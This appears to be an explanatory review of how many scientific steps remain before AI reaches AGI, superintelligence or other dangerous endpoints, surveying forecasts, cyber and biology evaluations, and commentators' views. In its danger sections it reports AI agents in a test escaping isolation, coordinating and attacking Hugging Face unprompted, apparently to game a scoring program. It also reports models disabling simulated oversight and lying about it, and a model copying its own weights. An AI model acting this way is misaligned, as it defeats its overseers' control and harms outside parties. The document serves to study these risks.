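# How many unsolved steps separate current AI from dangerous machines?

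## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. How far off such a system is depends partly on how many scientific and technical problems researchers must still solve to build it. Estimates range from no remaining problems to the need for a complete science of the mind.

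The lowest estimate comes from *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page raises the possibility that no real obstacles remain, and that minor adjustments to current techniques will be enough, or will at least yield AIs that can build slightly smarter AIs, which build smarter ones in turn. At the other end of the range, the forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* puts the chance of human-like general AI by that year well under 0.1%, and argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, will not develop into it. An older article in the magazine Skeptic argues that the missing piece lies in neuroscience, which has no unifying theory, so nobody knows what to build, let alone how.

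These writers disagree about the facts, but they are also counting different things. A step is a scientific or technical problem that somebody must solve before AI reaches a stated endpoint, which is the kind of machine the writer is counting toward. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, proposed breaking predictions about AI into parts before judging them. They examined five famous cases, including the Dartmouth conference that launched the field in 1956 and the forecasts of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. A count of remaining steps can be broken into an endpoint, a list of steps, a reason to think that each step is necessary, and an estimate of how hard each one is. Most public statements include only one or two of these.

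### The endpoint

The endpoint that commentators name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ in how much they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Language models drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and researchers checked and revised it. The forum post's definition is stricter: a system that thinks, plans and learns just as humans do, and that needs no more examples than a human does to learn something.

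That extra clause changes the number of unsolved steps. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. The forum post's definition requires human-level sample efficiency, so reaching it is automatically a necessary step. Under RAND's definition, it is necessary only if a machine cannot do most paid work without it, which is an empirical claim that needs support. A machine that needed a million examples to learn accounting, where a trainee needs fifty, would fail the forum post's definition but might still be able to do the accounts.

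Sources can use the same term for different levels of ability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, adopted Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's definition of "high-level machine intelligence", under which a system must carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite uses the same phrase for machines that outperform humans at every task. The survey's median forecast was 2047 for such machines and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause only some of the disagreement over dates, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different views.

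Superintelligence is a higher endpoint than AGI, meaning a system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither definition includes danger. A machine well short of AGI might do serious damage, and an AGI might do none, so the number of steps to AGI may differ from the number of steps to catastrophe.

### How developers build a current system

Nearly every system in this dispute has a large language model (LLM) at its core. An LLM is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers find useful values for the weights by training the model, rather than writing its abilities in by hand.

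Training begins with pretraining on text. A program splits an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the network one passage after another. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error there is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The error is about 0.7 when *p* is one half, about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, and zero when *p* is one. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting the next token well often takes more than grammar. For example, a network that can do some physics can better predict the last line of a worked physics problem. Training on this single task therefore teaches the network facts, languages, programming and some capacity to reason.

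After pretraining, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. This further training is called post-training, and developers increasingly look to it for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review.

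A finished model can also do better by computing for longer. It writes out intermediate working before it answers, or makes several attempts and keeps the best. Researchers call this inference-time scaling. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the 96 experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), added a late note to it about o3, an OpenAI model that had just beaten all earlier ones on several of the field's hardest tests. One was a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He thought the results suggested that more computing power per problem may help overcome earlier limitations, but he noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 did on open-ended work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the technique as widespread among developers.

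Ordinary software passes the model's output to tools such as a search engine or a command line, returns the results to the model as new text, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. A system that plans and acts this way with little or no human oversight is called an agent. The software can also keep memory files, which are notes that the model writes in one session and reads in the next.

Developers normally fix a model's weights when training ends, and can change them only by training it again. A model that has spent a month on one company's accounts has the same weights as on its first day. What it has learned is in its notes and the text it is currently processing, and is lost if the software drops them. Human learning, by contrast, changes the brain itself. Several commentators regard lasting learning after deployment, called continual learning, as a missing step. Others expect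 better notes and longer input texts to be enough.

A paradigm is the basic method by which developers build and train AI systems. The current paradigm combines LLMs with reinforcement learning. A missing step may be an addition to this paradigm or the discovery of a different one, which would be a much larger step.

### New ideas, engineering and scale

Some steps take a new idea, some take more scale, and some take engineering. The history of LLMs has a fairly clean example of each. The transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, was a new idea. Earlier language networks mostly processed a passage one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer compares each token directly with the others in view, and can train on whole passages at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came from more scale. Its design was almost the same as its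 predecessor's, but it was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion weights instead of 1.5 billion. It could translate, answer questions and write passable news stories. ChatGPT, two years later, was mostly engineering. OpenAI took a model of the same family and trained it to hold a conversation, using a method for learning from human ratings that researchers had developed years before. If Anyone Builds It describes the change as retraining the model "a little".

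A breakthrough is a step that needs a new idea rather than more computing power, data or engineering. The distinction matters because nobody can schedule the discovery of a new idea, whereas companies can plan for the other steps. They can put a price on more computing power and data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by companies that have done so. Managers can also draw up a schedule for engineering projects, even though these overrun.

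Some advances are harder to classify. Inference-time scaling lets a model compute for longer, but models became good at using the extra time only after developers trained them by reinforcement learning to write out useful intermediate steps. Whether that training was a new idea or engineering is debatable. One person might have predicted that reasoning needed a breakthrough and another that it needed only more computing power, and both could have said that o3 proved them right. Two commentators who both say "one breakthrough" may therefore mean quite different amounts of work.

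### An old question

People were estimating how much work remained before the field was called artificial intelligence. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts, that sixty programmers working for fifty years could produce a machine that thinks as well as a person. He treated the problem as engineering that would take 3,000 person-years of labour. In a 1959 passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, the statistician I. J. Good described one hard step followed by scaling up. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce the equivalent of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce the equivalent of a baby Newton.

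John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth conference and is usually credited with the term "artificial intelligence", came to think that the missing steps were ideas. The Stanford laboratory he founded in the 1960s set out to create a working AI within a decade, according to his obituary (Markoff, 2011). But in notes for an interview under the title *AI: The Second Wave*, he wrote, "There are conceptual problems not even formulated" (McCarthy, 1987). Asked how long human-level intelligence would take, he could say only "between 5 and 500 years", and he added that a hundred years had passed between Mendel and the genetic code. Mendel worked out rules of inheritance from pea plants, but he could not have listed "decipher the code in DNA" as a remaining problem, because nobody knew that DNA carried heredity. If AI is in a similar position, any list of remaining steps is too short, and its author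 cannot tell by how much.

McCarthy kept to the range of five to 500 years for most of two decades. In his contribution to Sawyer and McCarthy (2002), *Ray Kurzweil*, a pair of replies to the futurist on the website Edge, he objected to Kurzweil's putting a date on human-level AI, writing that "Fundamental conceptual advances are required". He wrote that it might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take as long as 500. Lecture slides by McCarthy (2004) give the same two numbers. Asked whether computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written facts or bigger neural networks would be enough, he answered "No." In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) said that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. He also joked that the problem needed more than one Einstein but only a fraction of the Manhattan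 Project. Markoff's version is "1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth the resources of the Manhattan Project", while Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the joke to 1978 and gives 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

McCarthy's case for missing ideas rested on the claim that whenever people outdo computers at a task, the programmers do not understand the mental mechanisms it requires. If that is right, every gap between people and machines marks a missing idea, and one can count breakthroughs by listing failures. The rule suits programs in which people write the mechanisms by hand. It suits LLMs much less well, because developers can train a network to translate without understanding how a person does it. McCarthy allowed in his slides that a learning system might reach human-level performance without anyone gaining that understanding.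 His flat "No" to bigger neural networks looks too strong after GPT-3, though GPT-3 depended on the transformer, which was also a new idea. So a present-day failure is weak evidence of a missing breakthrough until somebody explains why scale or engineering could not fix it.

### Why people count

People on both sides of the debate about AI's dangers use the number of remaining steps as a premise. One side argues that if LLMs cannot become AGI and nobody knows what could, the hazards of AGI are remote and governments can attend to other things. On the other side, *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that obstacles may exist but argues that the field is good at removing them. Computers struggled for decades to tell a picture of a cat from one of a car, until the neural network AlexNet brought a sudden advance in image recognition in 2012, and far more researchers work in the field now. Sarma and colleagues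 report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the foremost AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, governments would have to do much of their preparation in that time.

Both arguments depend on how quickly breakthroughs come, which the number of missing breakthroughs does not show. The argument that the danger is remote because a breakthrough is missing assumes that breakthroughs come slowly, and the argument that the danger is near because only one or two are missing assumes that they come quickly. McCarthy thought new fundamental ideas were needed, but he concluded only that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. A range of five to 500 years does not show that the danger is either near or remote.

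## Which machine counts as dangerous

The number of steps left before AI is dangerous depends on which danger the writer means. Four kinds of machine come up in the debate: a tool that helps people cause mass harm, an agent that does serious damage without authorisation, a system that permanently escapes human control, and a superintelligence. A superintelligence would need nearly every ability on anyone's list, whereas a tool needs only the skill its user lacks.

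### A tool that helps people cause mass harm

In this case, people intend the harm and use the model for its expertise, so the model doesn't need its own goals, lasting memory or the ability to work unsupervised. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that AI developers and the government institutes that test their models now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern.

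In biology, the best LLMs outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs help beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. They taught participants only safety techniques and didn't tell them which materials to use. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

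With only nine successes in total, the trial could not measure the effect precisely, and the true ratio between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6. The LLM group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If those errors were the main obstacle, the remaining step is greater accuracy and better coaching in physical work, neither of which obviously requires a new idea. The models tested are also more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence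 about what current ones can do for a novice.

Cyberattacks require no physical skill, and people already use AI to help with them. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers connect a model to conventional hacking tools so it can plan a step, check the result and adapt the next attempt. In late November an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government has not identified the tools, and pensions and benefits went out as normal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* mentions separate AI-assisted attacks that recently hit the Canadian government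 and the European Commission. These attacks did harm, but nothing on the scale of a catastrophe.

### An agent that does serious damage without authorisation

An agent of this kind must be able to complete a long task on its own, recover when a step fails, and break into defended systems. It must also do something its operator did not ask for. Evaluators can measure the first three abilities by telling a model to attack a simulated network, but this test does not show whether the model would attack without being told to.

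The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts. It had also completed a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six could be chance, so the first completions of the second network are better evidence of improvement. Both networks were easy targets because they had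 no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and AISI gave the model network access at the start.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI had not expected any public model to solve it in 2026.

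AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off and no security team on the network. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no passwords. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade capable defenders (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

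Developers also set their own danger thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating its models' risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. Diario TI reports that OpenAI now rates both Astra models Critical. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware, reports that the model's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved an "Elite" challenge.

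The best evidence about unauthorised action is an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research non-profit, thought the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI has stated that Astra was not involved, so a model need not be as capable as Astra to do this. No technical step remains before an agent can break into an outside organisation without being told to, though people can still disagree about whether such a break-in counts as serious damage.

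### A system that escapes human control for good

Permanent escape requires a good deal more than a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it either extremely costly or impossible. It lists seven relevant capabilities:

- acting autonomously on short and long plans
- deception
- inferring what people believe and want
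- situational awareness, meaning the use of information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is in a test
- evading oversight
- persuasion
- copying itself and adapting the copies

Experts disagree on which combination of abilities would be enough, and at what level. The system would also have to tend to use these abilities against people's intentions, and people would have to deploy it where it could do so.

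Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that meet three conditions. The first is advanced capability, which means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict what would happen if it tried to stop people turning it off, about as well as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board.

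Carlsmith worried that, because power helps with almost any objective, a system that met all three conditions and had a badly chosen objective would have a reason to acquire resources and resist correction. He deliberately set the conditions below AGI and superintelligence, so a system could meet them without being able to do most jobs. He treated them as roughly necessary rather than sufficient, and he doubted that any threshold is both.

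The possibility of building such systems is also only the first of six premises in Carlsmith's argument. The others are that people will have strong incentives to build them, that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are still attractive to deploy, that some systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless, and that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the first premise at about 65% by 2070 and all six together at about 5%, later raising the second figure to more than 10%. His original numbers imply that, once such systems are possible, the other five premises have only about an 8% chance of all being true. Most of his doubt was therefore about what would happen after the systems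 became possible, which a count of technical steps can't measure.

Current models meet some of Carlsmith's conditions. They plan within the tasks they receive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. It is less clear whether current models outperform the best humans at anything that confers power. The unsolved "Elite" challenges are a reason to doubt that they do so at hacking.

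In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that no existing system had the abilities needed for a loss of control. Agents failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. In one laboratory study a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server, but models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. Part of this assessment is out of date, because the replication scores it charts come from the older models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, and GPT-6 Astra has since worked through Zero Energy without help in a median of 42.6 hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated in August that capabilities remain insufficient for loss of control, but it relied on the same series of reports.

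Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined the quality of 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three raters independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. No study did well on whether its findings would hold in real use, and the two studies of replication had conflicting results. Uuk and colleagues thought the evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, because a model may have memorised facts about itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, describes leading models as starting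 to show it reliably. The 19 studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, so they cannot resolve the question for later ones.

Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who previously led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the Hugging Face attack came much closer to an escape. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He thinks the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Those are differences of motive, so if he is right, few technical steps remain, and a change in what training rewards might be enough. The incident is weaker evidence that the agents could have kept running once people tried to stop them. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident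 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, when it moved to contain them. The week's delay is worrying, but the agents did not have to survive a determined effort to shut them down, as they would for an escape to be permanent.

### Superintelligence

A superintelligence must far outdo people in nearly every field, so a model that excels in only one, even a dangerous one, does not qualify. Current models are still uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, yet Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in December, in the AI newsletter *AI #197*, that it had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. This is one user's opinion, and he mostly kept using an older Anthropic model.

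There is no agreed list of what is missing. AI systems might do much of the remaining research themselves, though fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened (Business Standard, *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*). Christiano thinks AI agents could soon be better than the best humans at almost everything. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue.

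Claims that AI is "one or two breakthroughs" away usually refer to this endpoint or to AGI. They may be correct but may not apply to the danger from a novice with a chatbot or a swarm of agents in a badly isolated test.

### Whether capability amounts to power

All four endpoints describe what a machine can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think this focus on capability is mistaken. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly without resembling a separate species. They expect the same of AI for the foreseeable future and think governments should treat it accordingly.

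Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a technology from innovation, which turns it into useful products, and from diffusion, in which society adopts those products. The law review site Jotwell gives the example of a new LLM, a legal research tool that uses it, and law firms' adoption of the tool. Most recent advances in AI are inventions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy the technology. A long chain gives people time to notice problems and many places to intervene.

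Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They argue that people dominate the planet because of their tools rather than their raw intelligence, and that AI is one more tool. In their view, the idea of a superintelligence stops making sense once capability and power are separated. A highly capable system without the authority to move money can move it only if somebody grants that authority or the system finds a way to take it. They would limit what systems can take through ordinary engineering, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system the least access it needs. They prefer this resilience to nonproliferation, which would keep powerful models in a few hands. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If they are right, the number of missing breakthroughs hardly matters, because deployment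 and defences determine how much harm AI can do.

The biology trial supports them. Models that beat experts on written tests gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan makes the related point that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. Much of the British cyber evidence fits as well. IBTimes UK reports that, in the NCSC's view, the recent AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities. The attacks were, however, faster, more persistent and cheaper. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* adds that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, such as phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Organisations can close many of those routes with measures they already know about.

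The Hugging Face attack fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account badly. The agents acted during a developer's test, before any customer had used them, so slow diffusion did not protect the victim. No one had granted them access to Hugging Face's systems, either. Permissions are enforced largely by software, so an agent that is good enough at breaking software can turn capability into power, at least against some targets. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that tighter isolation and better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

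That reply depends on how fast defenders work. Diario TI reports that Haigh believes the newest models can probably breach some British organisations unaided. He thinks defenders could detect such attacks, but that this would help only if they reacted in time. He expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to gain the same ability during 2027. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company's safeguards do little to restrain someone who runs and modifies another model on their own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good argument that capability does not automatically bring control, but their argument that serious harm must wait for deployment is weaker.

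The table sets out the steps that appear to remain as of December 2026.

| Endpoint | Technical steps remaining | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that helps people cause mass harm | Cyber: none for AI-assisted attacks. Biology: more accurate advice and better coaching in physical work | Whether 2026 models already help novices enough; whether cheaper cyberattacks add up to mass harm |
| Agent that does serious damage without authorisation | None for a break-in; beating active defenders is unproven | How much damage counts as serious |
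| System that escapes human control for good | Reliable self-replication, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, all in combination over long periods | Whether any of these needs a breakthrough, or mainly a change of motive, as Christiano's account suggests |
| Superintelligence | No agreed list | The number of breakthroughs, and whether the concept makes sense, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny |

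## What prominent commentators say is still missing

Many of the best-known people in AI have listed what they think must still be solved to reach AGI or superintelligence, or have at least estimated how many steps remain. The most quoted estimate is from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who said in January that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*).

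The table sets his answer beside those of thirteen other people. The dates matter, because several of them have changed their minds.

| Commentator and date | Endpoint | Number of steps | What is missing | Are LLMs part of the answer? | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (2026) | AGI: every human cognitive ability, plus physical skill | One or two | Continual learning, memory, efficient context windows, long-term reasoning and planning | Yes, a key component | Serious, but he thinks people can solve the problems |
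| Oriol Vinyals, Google DeepMind (2026) | AGI | Two named | Learning from experience; producing real breakthroughs | Yes | Not part of his statement |
| Andrej Karpathy, now at Anthropic (2025) | Any economically valuable task at human level | Several | Continual learning, computer use, handling of images and other media, general ability | Yes | Moderate: a gradual loss of control and understanding |
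| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence (2025) | A system that can learn any job as a person does | One | The ability to generalise as people do | Not by scaling alone | High |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs (2026) | Human-like intelligence | One replacement design | World models | No | None about extinction |
| François Chollet, Ndea (2024) | Learning new skills as efficiently as people do | One main idea | Program search guided by neural networks | Only as a part | Low |
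| Gary Marcus (2020) | Robust AI, as reliable and flexible as an ordinary adult | Four | Hybrid design, built-in knowledge, reasoning, models of the situation | Only as a part | Moderate |
| Stuart Russell (2025) | AGI | No number | An understanding that scaling does not supply | Not by scaling alone | High |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2023–24) | AI more intelligent than people | No number | Nothing specific | Yes | High |
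| Yoshua Bengio (2025) | AGI: the abilities of a well-educated adult | No number | Long-term memory above all | Possibly | High |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2025–26) | Better than almost all people at almost all tasks | No number | Nothing specific | Yes | High |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (2025) | AGI, then superintelligence | None or one | Continual learning | Yes | High in some public statements |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) | Superintelligence | Possibly none | Nobody knows | Possibly | Extreme |

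### Additions to current models

Hassabis thinks that current models are the right foundation but lack a few things. For example, he wants a model's context window (the text it can process at one time) to keep what is important and drop the rest, as he says the brain does. He allows that scaling up existing ideas might supply everything that is missing, but if pushed he would bet that one or two new insights are needed. He is sure only that large models will be a key component of AGI, and leaves open whether they will be the only one.

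He was confident of this partly because he thought pretraining, post-training and longer thinking could all still improve, even with techniques DeepMind already knew. For continual learning, he pointed to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games from scratch, and to a related program that kept building on what it had already learned. He would like to combine those methods with large models. He conceded that games are much easier than the real world, and that nobody has yet found a way to make lasting changes to a large model while it is in use.

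By April he was more confident in the current approach. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, he told the start-up investor Y Combinator that he could not imagine it turning out to be a dead end, though "one or 2 things" might still be missing. The problems he named then were continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His list had changed little since January 2025, more than a year earlier, when he named reasoning, planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent new scientific hypotheses.

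His expected date has moved much more. In January 2026 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and by October he expected it within two to three, according to a Wall Street Journal profile that Mint republished as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to the progress of agents. That progress would be a good reason to expect the remaining research to go faster, but it doesn't remove any item from the list.

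Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the team behind Google's Gemini models, also names two gaps. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, a comparison from May 2026, Vinyals says that models still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Hassabis lists the first among the breakthroughs needed to reach AGI, but treats the second as part of what AGI means. Vinyals adds that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI. A reader could see his higher standard today as moving the goalposts or as correcting a standard that was wrong.

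In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later worked on Tesla's self-driving system, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents lacked continual learning, could not use a computer well, handled images and other media poorly, and were not intelligent enough. He thought fixing all this would take about a decade. Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, quotes Karpathy's complaint that the industry was pretending the models were amazing when the results were "slop".

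Ten weeks later Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He thought he could be ten times as powerful if he learned to combine the new tools properly. Alberto credits the change to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which developers tried out seriously over the winter holidays. In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic, where he is to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI*. He had changed his mind only about coding agents, a narrower matter than AGI, but by taking the job he is betting that LLMs can help find whatever else is missing.

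### What "one or two" contains

A few missing steps can still require a lot of work. Hassabis's count is the easiest to examine because he listed the steps right after giving it: continual learning, memory, context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. That makes four, or five if reasoning and planning are separate problems.

Reducing the four to two requires grouping some of them. Continual learning, memory and context windows all concern what a model keeps from its experience, so one method that selectively updated a model's weights might solve all three. Reasoning and planning over long periods would then be the second breakthrough. "One or two" is a fair description under this grouping, but the grouping is a guess, because nobody has found such a method. Better note-taking might fix a model's memory without giving it any lasting new skill, and a model that learned continually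 might still plan badly.

The number of missing steps grows again under Hassabis's standard for AGI, which requires all the cognitive abilities that people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. The system should be able to come up with something like general relativity, or create a genre of art as Picasso did. He would also require physical intelligence, such as that of elite athletes. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

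In January he thought current systems were nowhere near this kind of invention and a long way off in robotics, but he lists neither among the breakthroughs needed. He may expect both to follow from the ones he does list, but if they don't, they add two steps. Adding the consistency he asked for in April brings the total to seven or eight. He also concedes that scaling might be enough, in which case the number of breakthroughs, as opposed to steps, could be zero. His statements over a few months therefore support several different totals.

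### A deeper fault in how models learn

Ilya Sutskever names one gap, which he considers fundamental. He helped design AlexNet, was OpenAI's chief scientist, and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel suggested to him that models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed that this was confusing. He described a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

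Sutskever's explanation is that companies tend, perhaps without meaning to, to choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on, and that models generalise poorly from those tasks to others. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so. He also argued that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and would not make the model's mistakes.

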